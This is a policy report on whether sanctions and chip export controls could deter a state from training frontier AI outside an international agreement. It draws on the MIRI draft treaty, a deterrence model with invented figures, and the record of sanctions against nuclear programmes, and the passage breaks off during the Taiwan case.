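# Could Sanctions Deter a State from Building Frontier AI Outside an International Regime?

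## The question, and the agreements it concerns

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit or halt the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such an agreement would bind only the states that join it, so its drafters need a way to respond to a state that stays out and builds the technology anyway. Economic sanctions are usually the first response proposed. Whether the threat of sanctions could work is an open question. No agreement limiting advanced AI exists as of December 2026, so the threat is untested, and the nearest evidence comes from decades of sanctions against nuclear and missile programmes.

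Suppose the United States, China and most other states with large AI industries agree to cap the size of AI training runs and to let inspectors check. One government refuses. It already owns data centres full of AI chips, its companies go on training larger models, and it points out that it has broken no agreement because it never joined one. The members can let it carry on and risk being overtaken. They can impose sanctions, cutting off its chips, freezing its money and closing their markets to its goods. Or they can destroy the data centres. Sanctions look attractive mainly because the other two options look worse. They also reduce the members' own trade, and the members have to judge beforehand whether sanctions would stop the project or only punish the state.

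A single holdout matters because the pausing states would have only a short lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from late 2025, but even a generous reading leaves little time for pressure to take effect.

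Scholars of international relations call an agreement with rules, monitoring and penalties a regime. In the example, the government that refuses to join is a non-party. Once it trains models above the cap, it is also a defector, like a member that signs and then cheats.

Sanctions are economic or political penalties that one state or a coalition (the sender) imposes on another state, its firms or its people (the target) to change what the target does. Examples include freezing a central bank's reserves and banning purchases of the target's oil. An export control is a narrower measure that forbids the sale of particular goods, software or services to particular buyers, or requires a license for it. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to limit China's ability to buy or make them (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for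 AI, an NPT for AI*). A secondary sanction penalizes third parties for dealing with the target. For example, if the holdout buys its chips through a trading house in a neutral country, the coalition might bar that trading house from its own banks and markets.

A sanction can deter, compel or deny. It deters when the threat of it persuades a government not to start a project, and it compels when it pressures a government into stopping one already under way. It denies when it withholds things the project needs, making the work slower, more expensive or impossible, whatever the government wants. If the coalition announces, before the holdout has built anything, that any state training above the cap will lose access to dollar payments, it is attempting deterrence. If it imposes the same payment ban after training has begun, to be lifted if training stops, it is attempting compellence. Refusing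 to sell chips is denial. The distinction matters when judging past sanctions, because an embargo that delayed a project by three years may have succeeded as denial without changing the government's mind at all.

### Why an agreement would count compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the projects that build them. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts by processing enormous quantities of data. Training requires a vast amount of simple arithmetic, which engineers call compute and count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2×10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 and about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much, to train GPT-4.

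Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time anyone has measured them, the dangerous model may already exist. Developers can estimate the compute in advance. Inspectors can also look for the hardware, since a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one or a few buildings, along with the electricity to run them. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used in AI training.) They are unsure about sites below 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

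The weakness of this measure is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After two years, a fixed cap would permit models that would have needed about nine times as much compute when the parties signed. Belfield acknowledges that the case for building institutions around chips would be much weaker if scaling stopped producing gains, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. A state that sanctions cut off from new chips can still benefit from better algorithms, including ones that other people publish.

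### The MIRI draft

The most developed proposal comes from Scher and three colleagues, quoted above, in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. They published a full draft treaty with commentary in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, of May 2026, explains its fifteen articles in plain language. MIRI holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks, would most likely cause a catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. The draft therefore aims for a halt that might last decades. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a technical body under it would run inspections and update definitions.

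Under Article II, a training run above 10^22 FLOP would need monitoring and the approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Models that existed before the agreement could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed maximum. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the maximum. The drafters set the maximum below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They call all their numbers guesses that would need revision.

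Article II also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A government that wanted a large model only for its banks and hospitals would therefore face the same penalties as one racing to build superintelligence. The technical body could grant exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but a state outside the agreement has no obvious way to ask for one.

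Article V requires members to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen such chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, which is more than nearly all hobbyists could spend. The drafters calculated how long a cluster of this size would take to reach the training thresholds. They assumed low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their theoretical speed, so that sixteen H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a small unmonitored cluster could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week. The prohibited threshold is a hundred times higher and would take two years, but 100,000 chips could reach it in under three hours. A threat of future penalties therefore has much less time to deter a state that already has a few large data centres than a small state with no chips.

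Article VI requires members to get the technical body's authorisation before selling AI chips or the equipment for making them. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, while chip sales to non-parties carry a presumption of denial. Controls on chipmaking equipment are tighter, even between members, because the drafters worry about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Non-parties could still rent computing power inside member states, under monitoring, though the drafters note that members could withdraw that access too. In a separate post on states that stay outside, MIRI proposes further penalties, including import bans on AI services from non-party countries and restrictions on raw materials for the AI supply chain. It also proposes rewards for joining, mainly access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters and help with monitoring costs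 for poorer members.

Under this arrangement, a state loses access to chips by staying outside the agreement, before it has trained anything. The coalition therefore cannot also threaten a chip ban to deter the state from building, a consequence the drafters do not discuss. The remaining deterrents are general trade penalties, financial measures, and force. The chip ban can still slow the project, and an offer to lift it can still tempt the government to join. But treating the ban as a further deterrent to a state that has already decided to stay out is probably double-counting.

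Article XII sets out the penalties, which apply where there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, member or not, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to begin. The severe measures, which the draft calls Protective Actions, include cyber operations to sabotage the project, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and outside emergencies members should first try other approaches. The article names four: trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It does not rank the four, and the list is open-ended. MIRI's post summarises the penalties as a sequence that runs from sanctions through cyber interdiction to the seizure or disabling of hardware. A member that takes a Protective Action must state publicly what it is attacking and on what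 conditions it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. A state that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains liable to the same penalties after it leaves.

Sanctions after a violation are less certain than the word "ladder" suggests. The Executive Council may call for them after it finds that a member has broken the rules, but the draft sets no schedule of penalties. MIRI's *Summary* notes that members need not enforce the ban against non-members. They must only assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that others take. It is unclear whether a member that kept buying a holdout's gas would be impeding such measures, and the draft does not mention secondary sanctions, the usual tool for that problem. The emergency exception also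 leaves room to skip the economic stage. Because the Council acts by consensus, on a literal reading the United States and China could each veto any call for sanctions against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for each article, but warn that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Their precedents for sanctions are Iran and North Korea. MIRI's post presents North Korea as a good example of how the world can deal with a state that breaks such a norm, while the draft treaty's commentary on Article XV concedes that the penalties were not enough to make North Korea stop. The two statements are compatible if the first is about punishment, but a regime meant to prevent even a single violation needs to do more than punish violators.

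The drafters also expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly every other state, and that sanctions would suffice for the reluctant few. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a similar scenario in which the NATO states and China sign and the outsiders have much less, though not negligible, ability to build frontier AI. Unless members can physically switch off one another's chips, he expects the great powers to face only minor material pressure to comply, and he relies mainly on the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. In these designs, great powers use sanctions on everyone else, although at least one other proposal has a coalition of middle powers threaten the leading powers with them.

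### Certification as the price of trade

Two older proposals are less ambitious and would rely more directly on trade measures. Belfield sketches a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT bars its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states without safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to civilian nuclear plants. Belfield would set up a similar agency for AI, and members of the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. States that accepted oversight could still legally train frontier models, and a state that came into compliance later could regain access to the chips.

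Belfield expects the refusal to work because the chips are hard to stockpile. Each generation goes out of date within a few years at most, so a buyer that loses access steadily falls behind even if it keeps the chips it has. He also expects little collateral damage, because the restricted chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The drawbacks he lists include smuggling, encouraging other countries to build their own chip industries, and resentment in states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many advanced chips and might object to a two-class system. His scheme differs most from MIRI's over China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, and he builds the agreement on export controls that already mainly target China. China, the second-largest AI power, would then be the state under pressure, whereas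 in MIRI's draft it helps put pressure on others.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing oversight standards through access to markets. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than firms or projects, and states would prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from any uncertified jurisdiction. This penalty does not depend on who makes the chips, so it would also affect a country with its own chip industry. It would cover more goods as AI spreads through the economy, but that would also make it harder to impose. If most exporters use AI somewhere in their design or logistics, the ban would come close to ending trade with the whole country, and importing states would have to decide whether they could bear that loss.

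### Where governments stand

None of these proposals is near adoption, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist. But the United States and China, which would have to lead, have begun to talk. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold another round of AI talks by November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention limits. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, rather than a machine that outstrips humanity, as MIRI does. Trump told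 reporters at the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he put the American lead over China at a year or more.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the pledge appears in no written statement from the talks. Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reported Trump as saying that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy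 trillions of dollars of value. None of this binds either country to reduce its AI training.

On the Monday before the summit, however, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models. The United States is therefore restricting chips to try to win an AI race against China, whose cooperation it would need to end such a race. The Taiwanese daily United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Reuters expected the two presidents to meet again at the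 G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

No government has yet faced sanctions for breaking an AI treaty, so a forecast has to rely on the nuclear and missile cases. How well those cases apply depends on how closely a frontier AI project resembles a nuclear weapons programme. Cost matters to the comparison because a government weighs a penalty against what it would already spend on the project and what it expects to gain. Civilian use matters too, since a data centre that trains a forbidden model can earn money from other work for the rest of the year, whereas a warhead has no commercial use. Denying a state imported inputs works only as far as the state depends on them, and AI chips come from an unusually narrow supply chain. The size of the state also affects the outcome, because a threat that would frighten a small state dependent on the sanctioning countries' markets may have little effect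 on one whose own market those countries need.

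## How a threat of sanctions changes a government's decision

A government that wants to build frontier AI against a coalition's rules can build or abstain. If it builds, it pays for a project that may fail, and it probably suffers sanctions. If it abstains, it keeps the money and hopes the coalition leaves it alone. A threat of sanctions deters the government when it makes abstaining look better to the government itself, whatever outsiders think of the choice.

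Six quantities are enough for the comparison. V is the value the government places on success, q is its chance of succeeding, and K is what the project costs. L is the loss that sanctions would inflict, p is the chance that the senders impose and maintain them if the government builds, and r is the chance that the government faces them even if it abstains.

A government that builds can expect qV − K − pL. A government that abstains can expect −rL, which is zero only if it has no fear of sanctions at all. Abstaining is the better course when −rL is larger than qV − K − pL. Moving the sanctions terms to one side gives the condition for deterrence:

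(p − r) × L > q × V − K

The right-hand side is what the project would be worth to the government if there were no sanctions. The left-hand side is the extra loss the government would suffer by building. A loss it would suffer whether or not it builds gives it no reason to abstain.

### The terms of the comparison

V includes money, military advantage, prestige and, for some leaders, their hold on power. It depends partly on what other states do. If a government expects a rival to build while it abstains, V includes the benefit of not falling behind, so a regime that reliably restrains the rival lowers V even without threatening sanctions. V also depends on what the government believes about the technology. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would put V below zero and would not need to be threatened. Sanctions matter for governments that doubt the danger or think they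 can manage it, and those governments may set V very high.

L is the loss as the government feels it, which can be much smaller than the loss to the country. Pape (1997) points out in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that rulers can shift the burden onto people without political power. Under sanctions, black incomes in white-ruled Rhodesia fell while the white standard of living rose. Governments can also find substitutes and ration what they have, so first estimates of L are often too high.

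For p to be high, the coalition must detect the project, agree to act, and then hold the sanctions together. If, to use invented figures, it has a 90 percent chance of detecting the project, a 70 percent chance of then agreeing to act, and a 60 percent chance of holding the sanctions together after that, p is only about 0.38, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. The League of Nations failed at the second step when Italy invaded Abyssinia in 1935. According to *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the standard statistical study of sanctions, Britain and France wanted to stop the advance but feared driving Italy into an alliance with Germany, and the League left oil, the measure that would have hurt most, out of its sanctions. Sanctions can also fail later if an outside power, which this report's sources call a patron or "black knight",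 supplies and protects the target.

The term r measures assurance, the credible promise that a state that complies will escape sanctions. If a government thinks that the coalition will punish it whatever it does, r equals p, the left-hand side is zero, and even enormous sanctions cannot deter it. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Center for a New American Security, 2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller lists three conditions for deterring nuclear programmes. The threat has to be credible (p), the sanctions have to outweigh the benefit of the weapons (L against V), and the government has to believe that it can avoid sanctions by abstaining (r). Miller thinks that the United States has undermined the third condition by repeatedly punishing adversaries that had limited their programmes. Reddie and Walker (2025), in *Between Power and Promise*, likewise argue that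 sanctions depend on an implicit promise of relief, and that those imposing them have found the promise hard to keep.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how a high r can make sanctions fail. By Pape's figures, sanctions cut Iraq's gross national product (GNP) by 48 percent for more than five years, but it did not yield. Miller notes that the sanctions stayed in place although Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States also wanted Saddam Hussein out of office, and no concession on weapons would have met that demand. L was as large as sanctions have ever made it, but compliance would have brought him little relief, so p − r may have been close to zero.

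Denial changes the right-hand side of the inequality. Withholding chips lowers q, because the project may never get enough of them, and raises K, because smuggled or home-made substitutes cost more. Denial also avoids some of the problem with r, because it does not depend on the target's trust. The MIRI draft's chip ban applies to non-parties whether or not they build, so it adds nothing to the left-hand side, but it still lowers q and raises K.

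### Two invented examples

The figures below are invented, in billions of dollars, and serve only to show how the terms interact.

| | Small state | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success, V | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success, q | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Cost of the project, K | 30 | 500 |
| Loss from sanctions, L | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance of sanctions if it builds, p | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of sanctions if it abstains, r | 0.1 | 0.3 |
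| Extra expected loss from building, (p − r) × L | 70 | 200 |
| Expected worth of the project, q × V − K | 20 | 3,500 |

The threat deters the small state, because its expected loss of 70 exceeds its expected gain of 20. The threat falls far short of deterring the great power, although the sanctions would cost that state twenty times as much. The great power's project is far more likely to succeed, its rivals are less likely to hold a coalition together against it, and it expects to face sanctions for other reasons anyway.

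If the coalition became much more reliable, so that p − r for the great power rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the extra expected loss would rise to 1,200, which is still too little to deter it. L would have to exceed about 5,800. Even if sanctions were certain after building and certain not to follow abstention, L would have to exceed 3,500, so at these values better credibility and assurance could not deter the great power unless L also rose.

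Denying the great power chips changes the result more. If this halves its chance of success to 0.2 and doubles its costs to 1,000, the project is worth 1,000 instead of 3,500. The original threat of 200 is still too small to deter it, but the more reliable threat of 1,200 is enough. In this example, deterrence requires both the chip ban and the more reliable threat.

The threat may not keep deterring the small state. If the state's chance of success doubles to 0.1, perhaps because other people publish better algorithms, the project is worth 70 and the threat no longer deters it. If the state instead loses confidence in the coalition, the threat fails once r rises to 0.6, with the other figures unchanged.

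Compelling a state to stop a project is usually harder than deterring it from starting, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. Suppose the small state has spent 25 of its 30 billion, and early results have raised its chance of success to 0.15. Finishing is now worth 145 billion, while the extra loss from sanctions is still 70 billion, so a threat that would have deterred the state at the start would no longer make it stop.

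Governments do not know these quantities and may not weigh them by strict calculation. Officials disagree with one another, and leaders may care more about a defeat than about a gain of the same size. The inequality still helps identify why people disagree. For example, two people who both expect severe sanctions can reach opposite forecasts because one trusts the coalition's promises and the other does not.

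### The record of imposed sanctions

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions episodes between 1914 and 2000, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador after its coup. Some episodes had several targets, goals or phases, so the researchers counted 204 observations and judged 70 of them (34 percent) successful.

Hufbauer and colleagues gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and another for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A sender that got part of what it wanted with substantial help from sanctions therefore counts as a success (3 × 3), while one that got everything with little help from sanctions does not (4 × 2). They relied heavily on earlier scholars' accounts of each case and acknowledge that the scores involve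 a good deal of judgment.

The success rate varied with the demand. Sanctions succeeded in 51 percent of cases where the sender wanted a modest change, such as the release of a prisoner. They succeeded in 31 percent of attempts to change a regime, 30 percent of attempts at other major policy changes, and only 21 percent of attempts to stop minor military adventures. Where the aim was to impair the target's military potential, the category that includes many recent cases of states seeking nuclear weapons, they succeeded 9 times in 29, or 31 percent. But those successes include the two world wars, in which military force contributed more to the outcome than sanctions did.

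An AI limit does not fit neatly into these categories. Agreeing not to train very large models may be a modest concession for a state with no AI industry, but it is a major one for a state that expects AI to decide its military position. Nuclear cases have also been hard to classify. Hufbauer and his co-authors used nuclear non-proliferation as an example of a modest policy change in their 1990 edition, but their 2007 edition places states seeking nuclear weapons among the military cases.

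Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the 1990 edition and accepted 5. He required that the target concede a significant part of the demand, that the sanctions or the threat of them come before the concession, and that no other explanation be more credible. By his count, force settled 18 of the 40 cases, including India's dispute with Hyderabad in 1948, which ended when Indian troops conquered the territory in four days. In 8 others, the target made no meaningful concession. Another 6 were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property, and 3 were indeterminate.

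The five that survived are slight:

- The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933.
- South Korea gave up a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel in the mid-1970s.
- Canada decided in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.
- El Salvador agreed not to release three prisoners convicted of murdering Americans.
- Nepal stopped buying Chinese weapons after India partly closed the border in 1989.

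Pape thought the prisoner and embassy cases were trivial and doubted how much India's pressure explained Nepal's decision, since Nepal was also going through a democratic revolution. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of just over 4 percent. The rate rises to 6 percent without the cases he thought did not belong in the data, and to 9 percent if the doubtful cases also count as successes.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape had mistaken the study's purpose, which was to judge whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The disagreement is partly about which question matters, but Pape's rules also make it harder to credit sanctions. If a target conceded long after sanctions began and soon after a military threat, he credited the threat unless the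 target's leaders had credibly said otherwise. He attributes the British and French retreat in the Suez crisis of 1956 to Soviet nuclear threats, although Hufbauer and his co-authors had credited American economic pressure. When both kinds of pressure mattered, Pape's rule will usually credit force, while theirs will usually credit sanctions. The 2007 edition again reports a 34 percent success rate, but this does not settle the argument because it uses the same scoring method.

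The better test for an AI regime depends on what backs the sanctions. The MIRI draft allows sabotage and military strikes if other measures fail, so the relevant test is how much sanctions contribute alongside force. Pape's question applies to a scheme that relies on trade measures alone. Neither test is very informative about chip controls. Pape excluded embargoes that withhold critical goods to weaken a rival's armed forces, because they do not coerce by inflicting economic pain. The low success rate he found is therefore evidence about threats to L and leaves open how well a coalition can lower q.

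Researchers also dispute whether harsher sanctions work better. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 percent of GNP on average, against 1.6 percent for failures, excluding Iraq as an extreme case. Pape found no statistically significant relationship between cost and success in his recoded cases. Of the eight targets that lost 4.6 percent of GNP or more, only Nepal and, arguably, Lesotho yielded. Both were landlocked, and each depended on the neighbour pressing it. The inequality is consistent with either pattern, since a large L achieves little where the target values its project highly or expects no relief.

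Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. In CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), Dursun Peksen puts the academic consensus on the success rate of conventional trade and financial sanctions at about 40 percent, counting any meaningful change in behaviour as success. He gives about 20 percent for most targeted measures, such as bans on luxury goods or on trade with one sector. In *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (2025), Demena and van Bergeijk pooled 334 estimates from 37 studies published between 1985 and 2018. They conclude that sanctions succeed more often when the two sides traded heavily beforehand, when relations had been good, and when the states imposing the sanctions act quickly.

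They also found that four decades of research had produced no consensus on the size or even the direction of these effects. The average effect of prior trade is slightly negative in the raw estimates and becomes positive only after they adjust for differences between the studies. The finding on speed has a further weakness, because a target that gives in ends the episode, so successful sanctions would tend to be short even if duration had no effect on the outcome.

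### Threats that never had to be carried out

All these rates share a bias, called a selection effect, that matters for deterrence. A government that fears sanctions enough will give way when threatened, or will never begin the forbidden project. The senders then have nothing to punish, so the case does not appear in a list of imposed sanctions. Governments that do appear have usually heard the threat and decided to go ahead anyway.

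Under the inequality, a threat fails when the government values the project more than the extra loss it expects. Imposing the sanctions can then change its mind only if it learns something new, such as that the coalition was serious or that the damage is worse than it had expected. Threats can therefore succeed often even if imposed sanctions rarely do.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner looked for this effect in economic and regulatory disputes, where threats tend to leave a public record. Many of the disputes ended before the sender imposed sanctions, and those cases produced significantly larger concessions than the ones in which sanctions were imposed. This supports the idea that threats work better than punishment. But V is much smaller in a dispute over a tariff or a fishing rule than in one over a weapons programme, so the finding does not show that threats can stop a project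 a government considers vital.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) assembled a larger collection of 1,412 cases in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of them, and the other 567, or 40 percent, never went beyond a threat. Slightly more than half of the cases concern something other than trade. A case that ended with a threat is not necessarily a success, since the sender may have lost interest. The coders closed a case when they could find no mention of the threat for a year.

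Even this collection leaves out the successes of the kind of threat that an AI regime would make. American law threatens sanctions against any state that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorism. Morgan and colleagues count such a standing threat as a case only once a particular state breaks the rule, because counting every law-abiding country as a success would greatly exaggerate what threats achieve. That is sensible, since most of those countries never wanted to do what the law forbids. But it also means that the data include standing threats that failed to prevent a breach and omit any state that abandoned its plans because of the law.

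Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge the same gap. They concentrate on how the immediate target responded, because it is hard to know whether punishing one state deters others. They cite one attempt to measure this, in which Ioana Petrescu estimated from their data that sanctioning a party to a military conflict made it, and similar or neighbouring states, between 9 and 12 percent less likely to enter another conflict within five years. If the estimate is right, sanctions that fail against their target can still be useful as a warning. But the effect is small, and a regime that aims to prevent even one violation would need a much larger one.

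### Why rivals concede least

Drezner has argued that senders impose sanctions most readily on adversaries but get the smallest concessions from them, a pattern known as the sanctions paradox. He explains it by the two governments' expectations of future conflict. A sender that expects more conflict with a rival will accept considerable harm to itself in order to weaken the rival or show resolve. The rival also expects more conflict, and fears that conceding now would weaken it in the next dispute and teach the sender that pressure works. It therefore holds out even when the immediate harm is severe.

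The sender hesitates to threaten an ally unless sanctions would hurt the ally much more than itself. But an ally expects few future conflicts with the sender, so it worries less than a rival would about setting a precedent and can concede more easily. Drezner also expects some concessions from rivals, moderate ones when sanctions would cost the rival far more than the sender and minor ones when the costs are closer.

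He contrasts Iraq with Israel. In 1991 the United States withheld 10 billion dollars in loan guarantees to press Israel to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. The prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused and lost the June 1992 election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to freeze new settlements in return for the guarantees. The American pressure was far milder than the embargo on Iraq and was not backed by a threat of force. Apart from Israel's friendship with the United States, the two countries also differed in that Israeli voters, unlike Iraqis, could remove a government that had quarrelled with its main ally.

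More broadly, sanctions have succeeded more often against friendlier states. Hufbauer and colleagues recorded success in 46 percent of cases where relations had been cordial, 33 percent where they had been neutral, and 19 percent where they had been hostile. Only nine cases in the hostile group succeeded, and in seven of those the senders also used or threatened military force. Friendship may not be the whole cause, because sanctions also succeeded more often against democracies (47 percent) than against autocracies (28 percent), and many of a sender's friends are fellow democracies. The link with friendship was clearest for ambitious demands. For modest ones, neutral states gave way more often than friendly ones.

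Drezner's argument adds a term to the right-hand side of the inequality, because a government that defies a rival protects its bargaining position whether or not the project succeeds. Rivalry probably raises r as well. States that distrust each other impose sanctions for many reasons, so a target may reasonably doubt that ending one dispute will end the pressure. China already faces American chip controls although no AI regime exists, and a Chinese official could reasonably expect many of any further controls threatened to come even if China complied.

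A coalition led by both the United States and China would be better placed to deter other states, because few of them are on bad terms with both countries and a state that quarrelled with one could no longer count on the other's support. This is an inference from Drezner's argument, and no case in the sanctions record tests it, but it is a reason to prefer the arrangement in the MIRI draft to one in which American allies try to restrain China.

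## Nuclear programmes that dependent states gave up or never began

Nicholas Miller looked for the selection effect in the history of nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of sanctions has kept states that depend on the United States from starting one. His 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, adds case studies of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe et al. 2019) collects four scholars' reviews of the book and Miller's reply.

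The argument is that leaders consider how much American sanctions would hurt them before they start a nuclear programme. Those whose countries rely heavily on American trade, or on American aid or troops, will probably abstain if they expect Washington to act. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions against them usually fail. But sanctions would also usually fail if they were useless, so the argument needs evidence about states that never faced them.

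### The laws behind the threat

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. American policymakers concluded that the NPT was not enough by itself, and Congress began to write penalties into law.

- The Symington Amendment (1976) cuts off American economic and military aid to a state that buys or sells enrichment technology without accepting international inspection of all its nuclear sites. Enrichment concentrates the form of uranium that can fuel a bomb.
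- The Glenn Amendment (1977) does the same for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and for states that explode a nuclear device.
- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978) bars sales of American reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states that refuse inspection of all their nuclear sites.
- The Pressler Amendment (1985) applied only to Pakistan. It allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

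The Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls laws of the first sort "generic", because they can apply to any country, unlike the measures that Congress and the UN Security Council aimed at Iran, Iraq and North Korea by name. The generic laws' main effect was to make the threat of sanctions more credible, which raised p in the inequality, the chance that sanctions would follow if the state built. Miller noted in his CNAS essay that the United States had no sustained record of imposing such penalties before the 1970s, so a government could reasonably doubt that it would. Under the new laws, a president who wanted to overlook a friendly state's programme usually had to do so openly, by issuing a waiver or a certificate.

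### What Miller measured

Miller's statistical study covers a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He measures dependence on the United States by a country's trade with it, the American economic and military aid the country receives, and the American troops stationed there. He finds that dependence is associated with nuclear restraint mainly after 1976, as he would expect if the threat of sanctions works as he says, because leaders then had reason to believe it. The pattern remains when he accounts for NPT ratification, which also lowers the odds that a country will pursue the bomb.

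He also compiled a data set of American non-proliferation sanctions. Once a programme had begun, sanctions succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or 14 percent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea from 2002.

According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller's research, nearly a dozen states began nuclear programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq did so in the following three decades. Both depended very little on the United States. In his doctoral dissertation, Miller (2014) attributes most of the decline to the threat of sanctions. The raw counts alone cannot establish that, because much else changed in the same years. There are also so few programmes that reclassifying two or three could noticeably change the statistical results.

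### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon had withdrawn an American division from the country. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger American loans for its next nuclear power station and the wider security relationship. About 40,000 American troops were still in the country, facing North Korea. In January 1976 South Korea cancelled the French plant and kept its civilian power programme.

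The Symington Amendment did not become law until June 1976, so South Korea gave way to direct pressure from diplomats and lenders before any automatic penalty existed. The case therefore supports Miller's view of dependence better than his emphasis on legislation.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It had a research reactor from Canada and was working on reprocessing. In 1976 Washington warned that this work would jeopardise nuclear cooperation, which provided the reactors and fuel for Taiwan's power programme. Taiwan also depended on American arms and an American defence treaty while most governments were switching recognition to Beijing. Its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised in September 1976 to give up reprocessing. The following year, after American inspectors found grounds for suspicion, Washington made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing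 work and temporarily shut the research reactor.

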